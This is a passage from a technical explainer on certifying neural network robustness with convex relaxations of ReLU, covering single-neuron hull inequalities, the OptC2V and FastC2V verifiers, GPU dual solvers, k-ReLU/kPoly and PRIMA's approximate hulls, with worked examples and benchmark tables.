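A method that improves on any of these points may get past the barrier. One option is to relax a ReLU together with the affine layer before it, so that the constraints involve the neuron's individual inputs as well as their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) turns this idea into a fast propagation algorithm and reports better results than the strongest algorithm the barrier permits. Another option is semidefinite programming, which also constrains products of neuron values. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) used it to raise the share of MNIST images proven robust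 on an adversarially trained convolutional network from 1% with LP relaxations to 88%.

Constraints on several neurons at once can directly restore some of the lost correlations. They take longer to compute, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) proposes adding them only for a small subset of neurons where the single-neuron bounds are too loose.

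## Can one neuron be bounded more tightly through its inputs?

The triangle relaxation relates a neuron's output y only to its pre-activation z. This pre-activation is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs, z = w·x + b, so many different inputs x give the same z. To speed up exact MILP solvers, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) relaxed the weighted sum and the ReLU together in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, so that the constraints relate y to the individual inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* removes the binary variable from their formulation and uses the resulting inequalities in faster, incomplete verifiers.

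Each of these constraints still involves only one ReLU, so researchers often call this a single-neuron relaxation too. But it lies outside the family that Salman and colleagues studied, so their limit does not apply to it.

### The maximum of two numbers

A network can compute the larger of two numbers with a single unstable neuron, because

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum of the output is 1. The pre-activation x₁ − x₂ ranges from −1 to 1, and the triangle gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The output is then at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at the input (1, 1). The actual ReLU outputs 0 there, but the triangle allows y = 1/2.

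Two other inequalities also hold for every allowed input:

y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ 1 − x₂.

The new bounds y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ 1 − x₂ hold because y is either 0 or x₁ − x₂. Both right-hand sides are at least 0, and both are at least x₁ − x₂ because x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ ≤ 1. Adding x₂ to both sides of the second bound shows that the output is at most 1. The triangle's upper line is the average of the two new bounds, so it is never lower than the smaller one. At (1, 1) the new bounds are 1 and 0, and their average is the 1/2 that causes the error.

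The multi-neuron method k-ReLU does not improve the bounds on this network, because it bounds groups of unstable neurons and this network has only one such neuron. Choosing a different network for the same function would not help the triangle relaxation either. As Mao and colleagues note, Baader and colleagues proved that it cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs.

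### Why the triangle is still optimal

The triangle is the convex hull of the pairs (z, y). The new inequalities describe the convex hull of the points (x, y), which lies in n + 1 dimensions for a neuron with n inputs. If we replace x by z = w·x + b throughout this hull, we get the triangle back, because an affine map turns the hull of a set into the hull of its image. So no inequality in z and y alone can improve on the triangle. The new inequalities are more precise because they can give different limits on y to inputs that share the same z.

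In the example, (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 1) both have z = 0. The point (1/2, 1/2) is halfway between (1, 0), where y = 1, and (0, 1), where y = 0, so every convex relaxation must allow y = 1/2 there. But (1, 1) is a corner of the box, so it is not an average of other allowed inputs, and the larger hull allows only y = 0 there. The triangle depends only on z, so it must allow y = 1/2 at both points.

The difference can grow with the number of inputs. Anderson and colleagues consider a neuron that adds up an even number n of inputs, each between −1 and 1 (they allow any symmetric range). If half the inputs equal 1 and the other half equal −1, the sum and the true output are both 0. The triangle allows outputs up to n/2, which is 50 for a neuron with 100 inputs. The hull over the box allows only 0, again because the input is a corner of the box.

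The new inequalities also remove the whole error in the toy network with pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, where both inputs lie between −2 and 2. They include

ReLU(z₁) ≤ x₂ + 2 and ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2 − x₂.

The two outputs therefore sum to at most 4, which raises the lower bound on −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) from −6 to the exact value, −4. z₁ and z₂ are correlated through their shared inputs, so here it is enough to constrain each neuron separately in terms of those inputs, without a constraint that contains both neurons.

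### The family of upper inequalities

Take a neuron with n inputs and nonzero weights, where each input xᵢ lies between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. The lower side of the relaxation is still y ≥ 0 and y ≥ w·x + b. The upper side is easiest to write with these quantities:

- rᵢ = |wᵢ|(Uᵢ − Lᵢ) is the largest change that input i can make to the pre-activation.
- tᵢ is the position of xᵢ in its range, from 0 at the end that makes the pre-activation smallest to 1 at the end that makes it largest. It equals (xᵢ − Lᵢ)/(Uᵢ − Lᵢ) if wᵢ is positive and (Uᵢ − xᵢ)/(Uᵢ − Lᵢ) if wᵢ is negative.
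- u is the largest pre-activation over the box, and l = u − (r₁ + … + rₙ) is the smallest.

Now choose a set I of inputs and one further input h. Write R for the sum of rᵢ over the inputs in I. If R ≤ u < R + r_h, then every input in the box satisfies

y ≤ Σ rᵢtᵢ + (u − R)·t_h, where the sum runs over the inputs in I.

Theorem 1 of *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* states that these inequalities, together with the two lower bounds and the limits of the box, exactly describe the convex hull for an unstable neuron.

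The formula comes from starting at the corner of the box where every tᵢ is 0 and raising the inputs to 1 one at a time, in any order. This increases the pre-activation from l to u. The ReLU outputs 0 until some input h brings the pre-activation to zero or above. The inputs raised after h make up I, and each adds its full rᵢ to the output. The linear function that matches the ReLU at all these corners has coefficient 0 for inputs raised before h and rᵢ for inputs in I. The coefficient of h is u minus the sum of the other coefficients. This function is never below the ReLU on the rest of the box because raising one input adds at least as much to the output when the other inputs are higher. The proof formalizes this argument using the theory of submodular functions.

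In the max example, r₁ = r₂ = 1, u = 1, t₁ = x₁ and t₂ = 1 − x₂. Taking I = {1} and h = 2 gives R = 1, so t_h has coefficient 0 and the inequality is y ≤ x₁. Taking I = {2} and h = 1 instead gives y ≤ 1 − x₂.

Each pair (I, h) corresponds to an edge of the box along which the pre-activation changes from negative to non-negative. A box with n dimensions has many edges. The number of inequalities is at least n and at most

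⌈n/2⌉ · C(n, ⌈n/2⌉),

where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. A neuron with 10 inputs can need 1,260 inequalities, and one with 100 inputs about 5 × 10³⁰. The worst case occurs, for example, when all the inputs count equally and half of them must be at their upper ends before the neuron becomes active.

### Finding the most violated inequality

An LP solver can work without the whole list. It solves the LP with a few constraints, looks for an inequality that the solution violates, adds it and solves again. Finding a violated inequality is called the separation problem, and here it can be solved quickly.

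Suppose the LP returns a point (x, y) that satisfies the lower inequalities. The routine computes every tᵢ and sorts the inputs by increasing tᵢ. It adds inputs to I in this order as long as the sum of their rᵢ does not exceed u. The first input that would push the sum over u becomes h. If y is greater than the right-hand side of the inequality for this I and h, the routine returns that inequality, which is the most violated one. Otherwise the point lies in the hull, so there is no inequality to add.

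The greedy order works because each inequality spreads a total weight of u over the inputs, with at most rᵢ on input i, and each unit of weight on input i raises the bound by tᵢ. The lowest bound therefore comes from putting weight on the inputs with the smallest tᵢ first. This is the fractional knapsack problem of filling a container of fixed size with divisible goods. Sorting the inputs takes time proportional to n log n, and a method based on weighted medians reduces this to time proportional to n. The LP with all the inequalities can therefore be solved in polynomial time, at least in theory.

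The same notation shows how much the inequalities can gain. The triangle's upper line is

y ≤ u/(u − l) · (r₁t₁ + … + rₙtₙ),

which also spreads a total weight of u, but in proportion to rᵢ over all the inputs. The best new inequality can therefore never be looser than the triangle built from the same l and u. The two agree when all the tᵢ are equal, for instance at the centre of the box. The gain is large when some inputs are near their low ends and others near their high ends.

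Anderson and colleagues add inequalities of this kind, each containing a binary variable, to an exact MILP solver. They report that a few rounds of separation cut solve time by orders of magnitude on verification problems for handwritten-digit classifiers.

### Two verifiers built on the inequalities

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* presents an LP-based verifier, OptC2V, and a bound-propagation verifier, FastC2V. Both compute pre-activation bounds neuron by neuron through the network. For each bound, OptC2V solves the triangle LP, adds the most violated inequality for every earlier neuron and solves again, for three rounds in total. It discards the added inequalities before computing the next bound.

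FastC2V starts from DeepPoly's lines. A backward pass computes a bound on the output, along with the network input at which the relaxation attains that bound. A forward pass then recovers the hidden neurons' values in the relaxation at that input. If a neuron's values violate any of the new inequalities, FastC2V replaces that neuron's upper line with the most violated inequality. It then repeats the backward pass and keeps the better of the two bounds.

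The paper works through a network with four ReLUs, one of which computes y = ReLU(−1.5p + q + 0.5), with p between 0 and 3 and q between 0 and 1.5. DeepPoly gives an upper bound of 4 on the network's output, attained at p = 1, q = 1.5 and y = 1.5. For this neuron, u = 2, p has t = 2/3 and r = 4.5, and q has t = 1. The routine starts with p, whose r already exceeds u, so I is empty and h is p. The resulting inequality is y ≤ 2 − 2p/3, which limits y to 4/3 at p = 1 and so excludes the point where DeepPoly attained its bound. Using this inequality as the neuron's upper bound lowers the bound on the network's output from 4 to about 3.83, compared with a true maximum of 3.

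Replacing a line can also make the bound worse, because an inequality that is tighter at one input may be looser at another. This is probably why running FastC2V for more than one iteration did not improve results in the experiments.

The experiments used networks published with ERAN, a verification toolbox. A name such as 6×100 gives the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method certified, excluding those the network misclassified. "Triangle LP" computes every pre-activation bound with the triangle LP, as LP-ALL does, so it represents the convex relaxation barrier. The last column counts the images for which a gradient attack found no adversarial example, which is an upper limit on how many could be certified.

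| Network | ε | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | kPoly | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 0.026 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 0.026 | 182 | 269 | 223 | 384 | 369 | 820 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.015 | 292 | 477 | 344 | 601 | 574 | 901 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.015 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
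| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 2/255 | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

FastC2V certifies more images than the triangle LP on six of the seven networks, although it uses only two inequalities per neuron. The exception is ConvBig, the only network in the set trained to be provably robust. FastC2V is also much faster than the triangle LP. On the 9×200 network, it takes 57 seconds per image, compared with 2,825 seconds for the triangle LP and 5.6 seconds for DeepPoly.

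OptC2V certifies more images than the paper's other methods and takes 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as the triangle LP. It closes 23% to 46% of the gap between the number of images the triangle LP certifies and the number on which the attack fails. The true share may be higher, because the attack probably missed some adversarial examples. OptC2V certifies more images than kPoly, a verifier based on k-ReLU, on five of the seven networks. The kPoly figures come from an earlier publication, so the running times are not directly comparable.

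The LP results for the three convolutional networks need some caution because, strictly speaking, the LP-based methods certified slightly altered networks. Very small weights made these LPs numerically unstable, so the implementation treated weights and computed bounds below 10⁻⁵ as zero.

### Solving the relaxation on graphics processors

Almost an hour per image is too slow for practical use, and branch-and-bound may need thousands of bounds for one property. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) replaces the general-purpose LP solver with two algorithms that work on the dual problem and run on graphics processors (GPUs). For given multipliers, each hidden variable takes its upper or lower limit at the minimum, depending on the sign of its coefficient. A GPU can compute this for many neurons and many branch-and-bound cases at once.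 However, the dual has one multiplier per inequality, and so exponentially many multipliers.

Their Active Set algorithm keeps only a few of these multipliers and leaves the rest at zero. It first improves the multipliers of the triangle constraints by gradient steps. Then, at fixed intervals, it runs a separation routine at the current minimiser and adds the multiplier of the most violated inequality for each neuron. In the main bounding experiment, it took 500 steps on the triangle constraints alone and then added two inequalities per neuron every 450 steps, up to a maximum of seven.

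Active Set needs more memory with each addition. The other algorithm, Saddle Point, avoids this by storing a few weighted sums per neuron instead of the multipliers, which affect the objective only through these sums. Each step moves towards a point where at most one multiplier per neuron is nonzero. The separation routine identifies that multiplier, so updating the sums takes little computation. However, Saddle Point must cap the total size of each neuron's multipliers, and a cap that is too low loosens the bound.

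On a normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 5/255, De Palma and colleagues compared Active Set with the commercial solver Gurobi, run on the triangle LP with one added inequality per neuron. After 600 steps on a GPU, Active Set already gave better bounds on average in about a twentieth of the time. It also gave better bounds in less time when both ran on a CPU, so the GPU explains only part of the advantage. All methods took their pre-activation bounds from fast propagation, which made the triangle baseline weaker than LP-ALL. The experiment therefore does not measure how far Active Set gets past the barrier.

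Another experiment used the bounds inside branch-and-bound on three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks with about 3,200 to 6,800 ReLUs. Each network had 100 properties, all of them true, with a one-hour limit per property. The table gives the mean time and the share of properties that timed out. In the Active Set rows, the verifier uses the triangle relaxation for cases that look easy and switches to Active Set when it expects the tighter bound to save enough splitting.

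| Method | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle dual on GPU | 827 s, 19% | 534 s, 12% | 253 s, 4% |
| With Active Set, 100 steps | 415 s, 7% | 163 s, 3% | 200 s, 2% |
| With Active Set, 600 steps | 360 s, 6% | 181 s, 3% | 148 s, 1% |
| With Active Set, 1,650 steps | 463 s, 6% | 286 s, 3% | 251 s, 1% |
| Gurobi, triangle LP and one inequality per neuron | 949 s, 15% | 762 s, 6% | 800 s, 2% |
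| Gurobi, MILP with the new inequalities | 3,228 s, 82% | 2,501 s, 64% | 3,339 s, 91% |
| ERAN | 806 s, 5% | 632 s, 9% | 546 s, 0% |

On the base network, 100 steps of Active Set reduced the average number of cases from 68,582 to 10,449 and halved the time. But tighter bounds do not always save time. Going from 600 to 1,650 steps made verification slower on all three networks. Gurobi with one inequality per neuron examined only 1,572 cases on the base network, but took longer than the triangle dual. The MILP approach, which had worked well on small digit classifiers, timed out on most properties.

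ERAN, which ran on different hardware, had fewer timeouts than the 100-step version of Active Set on the base and deep networks. The benchmark favours tight relaxations because its creators tuned each perturbation radius to make the property difficult to verify. On easier properties, a loose, fast bound is often enough.

### The inputs are not a box

The new inequalities are the tightest possible when every combination of inputs within their limits can occur. This condition holds in the first layer if the allowed images form a box. In later layers, a neuron's inputs are the outputs of earlier neurons, which depend on the same pixels and so vary together. The hull over their box includes combinations that the network never produces.

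De Palma and colleagues construct a network in which this loss outweighs the gain. Two neurons in its first hidden layer compute p = ReLU(d − 1) and q = ReLU(d + 1), where d is the difference between the two network inputs and ranges from −2 to 2. So p ranges from 0 to 1, and q from 0 to 3. A neuron in the next layer has pre-activation q − 2p. Over the box formed by these ranges, its maximum is 3, at p = 0 and q = 3, but q = 3 requires d = 2, which makes p = 1. The triangle LP for the first layer limits the pre-activation to 2.25, and the true maximum is 2.

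If a verifier uses the new inequalities with only the bounds implied by the box, its lower bound on this network's output is −1.286. Ordinary triangles built from the LP's pre-activation bounds give a tighter −1.227, and the true minimum is −1. De Palma and colleagues therefore keep the triangle constraints, with their separately computed bounds, and add the new inequalities. OptC2V does the same by starting from the triangle LP.

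Even when the inputs form a box, relaxing each neuron separately can lose precision. In the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), each neuron has only one input, so the family contains a single upper inequality, the triangle's upper line. The new relaxation is therefore no tighter than the triangles.

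## How does k-ReLU bound several neurons together?

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues introduced k-ReLU in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (2019). The method relaxes k unstable neurons of a layer jointly. Its inequalities can involve all k outputs, so they can capture some of the correlations between neurons that are lost when each neuron is relaxed with its own triangle. With k = 1, the method gives the ordinary triangle relaxation.

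### Two neurons, step by step

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and two neurons with pre-activations

a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂.

This is the hidden layer of the toy network with the input ranges halved. Let y₁ = ReLU(a) and y₂ = ReLU(b). We want an upper bound on y₁ + y₂. The true maximum is 2, half its value with the wider ranges.

Both pre-activations range from −2 to 2, so the triangles give y₁ ≤ a/2 + 1 and y₂ ≤ b/2 + 1. Adding these gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 + x₁, which allows a sum of 3.

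k-ReLU starts by finding lower and upper bounds on a, b, a + b and a − b. The separate limits on a and b would allow a + b to reach 4. But if the verifier first writes the sum in terms of the inputs, x₂ cancels and leaves 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. In the same way, a − b = 2x₂ lies between −2 and 2. Together these bounds describe the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2. All the information about the correlation between the two neurons comes from this step.

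k-ReLU then cuts the diamond along the lines a = 0 and b = 0. Both ReLUs are linear on each of the four pieces.

| Region | Outputs (y₁, y₂) | Corners (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | (a, b) | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | (a, 0) | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, −2) |
| a ≤ 0, b ≥ 0 | (0, b) | (0, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) |
| a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0), (−2, 0), (0, −2) |

Since the outputs are linear on each piece, the corners and their outputs determine the rest of the graph. Only five different points (a, b, y₁, y₂) occur:

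(0, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0, 2), (−2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 0, 0).

The joint hull is the convex hull of these five points. They form a simplex, the four-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron, which has five sides. Each side passes through four of the points and gives one inequality:

y₁ ≥ 0,  y₁ ≥ a,  y₂ ≥ 0,  y₂ ≥ b,  2y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ a + b + 2.

The first four inequalities are the lower sides of the two triangles. The fifth involves both neurons and makes the triangles' upper lines redundant. Because a + b = 2x₁, it simplifies to y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + x₁, which is 1 lower than the triangles' bound at every input. The largest possible sum is now 2, which is the network's true maximum. At x₁ = −1, the inequality forces both outputs to be zero, as they are in the real network.

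Singh and colleagues use these two neurons in a slightly larger network, where a neuron in the next layer computes y₁ + 2y₂. They want to prove that this value never exceeds 4. The triangles give an upper bound of 5, so the proof fails. The joint hull gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 and y₂ ≤ 2, and adding these gives y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 4, which proves the property.

### The procedure for a whole layer

For a group with pre-activations z₁, …, z_k, the verifier computes an upper bound on every combination

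c₁z₁ + … + c_k z_k, where each coefficient is −1, 0 or 1 and at least one is not zero.

Of the 3ᵏ − 1 such combinations, 2k give the usual bounds on single neurons, and the others relate several neurons. Together, the bounds define a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, that contains all the values the group can take. Roth (2021), in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, points out that bounding a combination is the same as bounding an extra neuron whose weights combine those of the group. Existing bound-propagation methods can therefore do this step unchanged.

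The verifier then cuts the polytope into up to 2ᵏ regions, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons, and computes the convex hull of the graph over all of them. Singh and colleagues use the software library cdd, which lists the corners of every region, with the neurons' outputs as extra coordinates, and then converts the combined list into inequalities. The verifier adds these inequalities to its LP, which it can use to check the property or to find tighter pre-activation bounds for the next layer.

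The constraints are valid for any polytope that contains the true pre-activations, but a tighter polytope gives tighter constraints. The best polytope would be the exact set of values that the relaxation of the earlier layers allows for the group, but finding it would take too much computation. Singh and colleagues found that coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 gave the most precise results in their experiments. Roth describes choosing the best coefficients as an open problem.

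k-ReLU improves on the separate triangles only if its bounds on combinations of the neurons' inputs cut off part of the box, because over a full box the joint hull is no tighter. Singh and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that k-ReLU's relaxation is strictly smaller than the triangle relaxation if the bounds do this for at least one group. But a smaller relaxation doesn't always give a better bound on the output, because the triangles sometimes already give the exact bound, as in the original toy network of Bunel and colleagues.

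### Why the groups are small

Treating all the unstable neurons of a layer as one group would be tightest, but 99 unstable neurons could produce 2⁹⁹ regions, or about 6 × 10²⁹. k-ReLU instead divides the neurons into separate groups of size k. With k = 3, the 99 neurons form 33 groups with at most eight regions each, for a total of at most 264.

The work for each group grows quickly with k:

| Neurons in the group | Bounds on combinations | Regions, at most | Dimensions of the hull |
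|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 26 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 80 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 242 | 32 | 10 |

Computing the hull is the slowest step. For v corners in d dimensions, the worst-case time of the best exact algorithms grows like v raised to the power d/2 (rounded down). Here d = 2k, so the exponent is k, and v also increases with k. The number of inequalities can grow just as fast, and each one makes the LP larger. The diamond needed only five, but for random polytopes in two to four dimensions, Ma, Li and Bai (2024) found in *ReLU Hull Approximation* that an approximate hull could need up to 99% fewer constraints than the exact one.

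Singh and colleagues therefore computed exact hulls only for groups of two or three neurons. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reports that the standard computation takes several minutes for a single group of four, so it introduces a faster approximate method.

For larger k, Singh and colleagues compute a hull for every subset of l neurons in the group and combine the constraints. Their "5-ReLU" uses l = 3, so each group of five requires ten three-neuron hulls. Each inequality involves at most three of the neurons' outputs, but because the subsets overlap, the relaxation is tighter than one that divides the same neurons into separate groups of three.

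A small example shows how much precision can be recovered by bounding neurons in subsets. Suppose three neurons have the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ as their pre-activations, with |x₁| + |x₂| + |x₃| ≤ 2. The true maximum of the sum of their outputs is 2. Each pair of pre-activations ranges over the same diamond as before, so the inequality from the first example applies to every pair.

| Constraints | Upper bound on the sum |
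|---|---|
| Three separate triangles | 4 |
| One pair and one triangle | 3 |
| All three pairs | 2.5 |
| One group of three | 2 |

Overlapping pairs remove three quarters of the error, and the rest requires an inequality that contains all three outputs.

### What kPoly certified in 2019

Singh and colleagues combined k-ReLU with DeepPoly in a verifier called kPoly. DeepPoly supplies the bounds on combinations of pre-activations. If DeepPoly alone cannot prove a property, kPoly tries again with an LP that includes the k-ReLU constraints. On the fully connected networks, it also uses LPs to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons.

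One test measured the ranges of the output scores for a digit classifier named 9×200, with ε = 0.015. The box formed by these ranges had a volume of 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with triangles, 5.1 × 10⁷ with groups of two and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three. Volume exaggerates the improvement because the box has ten dimensions, one for each digit. The geometric mean of the side lengths falls from about 29 to 5.9 and then to 3.5, which is still a large gain. Most of it comes from going from single neurons to pairs.

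The main experiment used the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, excluding those the network misclassified. It compared kPoly with DeepPoly and with RefineZono, which uses solvers to refine DeepZ's bounds. Each cell in the last three columns gives the number of images certified and the mean time per image.

| Network | ε | Images tested | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
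| MNIST 6×100 | 0.026 | 960 | 160 (0.3 s) | 312 (310 s) | 441 (307 s) |
| MNIST 9×100 | 0.026 | 947 | 182 (0.4 s) | 304 (411 s) | 369 (171 s) |
| MNIST 6×200 | 0.015 | 972 | 292 (0.5 s) | 341 (570 s) | 574 (187 s) |
| MNIST 9×200 | 0.015 | 950 | 259 (0.9 s) | 316 (860 s) | 506 (464 s) |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 0.12 | 980 | 158 (3 s) | 179 (707 s) | 347 (477 s) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 929 | 711 (21 s) | 648 (285 s) | 736 (40 s) |
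| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 2/255 | 630 | 359 (4 s) | 347 (716 s) | 399 (86 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 2/255 | 631 | 421 (43 s) | 305 (592 s) | 459 (346 s) |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 8/255 | 290 | 243 (12 s) | 243 (27 s) | 245 (91 s) |

kPoly certifies the most images on every network. The first five networks had no robust training, and on these it certifies roughly two to three times as many images as DeepPoly, though it takes minutes per image. The other four had adversarial or provably robust training, and the gain there is between 2 and 40 images. Singh and colleagues write that kPoly is faster than RefineZono on all networks, but their own figures show it to be slower on the ResNet, at 91 seconds against 27.

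kPoly treated only some of the ResNet's more than 100,000 neurons jointly. On the two ConvBig networks, it used triangles for the first three ReLU layers and 5-ReLU for the rest. On the ResNet and the two ConvSmall networks, it used triangles for the first ReLU layer and then chose group sizes that kept the number of three-neuron hulls at or below 500. On the fully connected networks, it used groups of three for the 6×100 network and groups of two for the others. According to Müller and colleagues, these fully connected networks have five or eight hidden layers, not the six or nine given in their names.

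kPoly's advantage comes only partly from the joint constraints. DeepPoly uses only one lower line per neuron, so even a triangle LP could improve on it. When tightening bounds on the fully connected networks, kPoly also encodes the second ReLU layer exactly with a MILP. Singh and colleagues ran a more direct comparison on the first 100 images for MNIST ConvSmall, where kPoly does not tighten the hidden neurons' bounds. It certified 20 images with triangles, averaging 9 seconds per image, and 35 with k-ReLU.

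This comparison still doesn't measure kPoly against the full convex relaxation barrier, because the triangle LP took its pre-activation bounds from DeepPoly. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* provides a better test because it uses a stronger triangle LP that recomputes every bound. kPoly certified more images than that LP on every network that both papers used except MNIST ConvBig.

One NeurIPS (2019) reviewer asked for comparisons with purely LP-based and purely MILP-based verifiers, since kPoly mixes the two. The final paper compares k-ReLU with a triangle LP on only one network and includes no exact solver, so it does not show how much of the remaining gap comes from the relaxation. The reviewer also pointed out that other work had achieved much higher certified accuracy by training networks to be verifiable.

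### Dependencies that k-ReLU misses

k-ReLU adds no joint constraint on neurons in different groups. If the two identical neurons in ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) fall into different groups with unrelated neurons, for instance, the output range can remain as wide as with triangles. kPoly groups together neurons with large triangles, a rule that doesn't look at correlation directly. In the test with 100 images, random groups gave looser bounds but certified 34 images, only one fewer.

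Stable neurons don't enter the groups either, although including them can make the relaxation more precise. To see why, add 2 to the second pre-activation in the first example, so that it becomes c = x₁ − x₂ + 2. This neuron is now always active, and its output is simply c. The true maximum of ReLU(a) + c is 4. Only one unstable neuron remains, so k-ReLU reduces to a triangle, which allows ReLU(a) to equal 1 at the input (1, −1), where c = 4. The upper bound is therefore 5. A joint hull that included the stable neuron would contain the inequality

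2·ReLU(a) ≤ a − c + 4,

which brings the bound down to the exact value.

Each hull also covers neurons from only one layer, as Baader and colleagues describe, and the LP links the layers through their affine equations. Errors from earlier layers carry over because the bounds on combinations of pre-activations come from a relaxation of those layers. In the ConvBig networks, for example, the starting polytopes for the deeper groups already include the error from three layers of separately relaxed neurons.

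## How does PRIMA compute joint bounds fast enough for larger networks?

k-ReLU can afford only a few small groups of neurons per layer because it computes an exact convex hull for each one. PRIMA replaces the exact hull with a slightly larger region that takes milliseconds to find. Müller and colleagues report that it can therefore process up to a hundred times as many groups. The groups can then overlap, so the constraints capture more of the correlations within a layer.

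### Two descriptions of a polytope

We can describe a polytope by listing its vertices (corners) or the linear inequalities that bound it. One list can be far longer than the other. A cube in n dimensions has 2n inequalities but 2ⁿ vertices, while the n-dimensional version of the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2 has 2n vertices and 2ⁿ inequalities.

We can intersect two polytopes by combining their lists of inequalities, and find their convex hull by combining their lists of vertices. k-ReLU needs both operations, the first to split a group's input region and the second to take the joint hull. Its bottleneck is the last step, converting the combined vertex list back into inequalities for the LP solver. On random input regions, Ma and colleagues measured an average of 0.38 seconds for a group of three neurons and almost ten minutes for a group of four. The exact hulls for four neurons had about 38,000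 inequalities on average.

### Adding one output at a time

PRIMA builds a group's constraints with the Split-Bound-Lift Method. Müller and colleagues illustrate the method with the diamond from the k-ReLU example, with its top cut off. The pre-activations a and b satisfy |a| + |b| ≤ 2 and b ≤ 1.2, and the outputs are y₁ = ReLU(a) and y₂ = ReLU(b).

The method first splits the region along a = 0, then splits each half along b = 0, so both ReLUs are linear on each of the four pieces. Next it adds y₂ as a third coordinate, setting y₂ = b on the pieces where b ≥ 0 and y₂ = 0 on the pieces where b ≤ 0. Each piece is now a flat polygon in three-dimensional space.

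The lifting step takes the hull of the two polygons in each half. For the half with a ≤ 0, this gives y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ b and two upper inequalities,

2y₂ ≤ a + b + 2 and y₂ ≤ 0.375b + 0.75.

The other half has the same inequalities with −a in place of a. The method then adds y₁, which equals 0 on one half and a on the other, and takes the hull of the two halves in four dimensions. The result is

y₁ ≥ 0,  y₁ ≥ a,  y₂ ≥ 0,  y₂ ≥ b,  2y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ a + b + 2,  y₂ ≤ 0.375b + 0.75.

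The inequality containing both outputs is the one k-ReLU found for the full diamond. The last inequality is the upper line of the triangle for b, which now ranges from −2 to 1.2. Every vertex of this region is a true state of the two neurons, so the method finds the exact hull in this example.

PRIMA adds the neurons' outputs one at a time, so most of its convex hull computations are in low dimensions. For a group of k ReLUs, it computes 2ᵏ − 1 hulls, each of two polytopes, and only the last hull has all 2k dimensions. With four neurons, eight of the fifteen hulls have five dimensions and one has eight.

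### Merging two polytopes by tilting inequalities

The Partial Double Description Method computes each of these hulls from two polytopes, P and Q, using both the vertices and the inequalities of each. A linear inequality holds on the hull exactly when it holds on both P and Q, so the task is to find inequalities that hold on both.

The classical Double Description Method handles one vertex of Q at a time and recomputes the full list of inequalities after each. The list can grow quadratically at every step, and so exponentially overall. PRIMA's method handles all the vertices together:

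1. It checks every inequality of P against the vertices of Q and keeps those that hold.
2. It pairs each inequality that holds with room to spare with each one that fails. It tilts the valid inequality towards the failing one, by adding a growing multiple of it, until the result touches a vertex of Q.
3. It repeats both steps with P and Q exchanged, and combines the lists.
4. It deletes any inequality whose touching vertices all touch some other inequality as well.

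A single ReLU with z between −1 and 1 illustrates this. Let P be the inactive piece of its graph, from (−1, 0) to (0, 0), defined by z ≥ −1, z ≤ 0, y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0. Let Q be the active piece, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Of P's four inequalities, only z ≥ −1 and y ≥ 0 hold on all of Q.

Tilting z + 1 ≥ 0 towards −y ≥ 0 gives z + 1 − ty ≥ 0. At the vertex (1, 1), this holds up to t = 2, which gives y ≤ (z + 1)/2, the upper line of the triangle. Tilting towards z ≤ 0 instead gives z ≤ 1, which touches only (1, 1). The upper line also touches that vertex, so the method deletes z ≤ 1, and it deletes z ≥ −1 for the same reason. The pass in the other direction adds y ≥ z, and the result is exactly the triangle.

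### Soundness and lost precision

A tilted inequality is a positive combination of two inequalities that hold on P, so it holds on P too. It also holds on Q, because the tilting stops before any vertex of Q violates it. Deleting inequalities can only enlarge the region. The result therefore contains the true hull, including every true state of the network.

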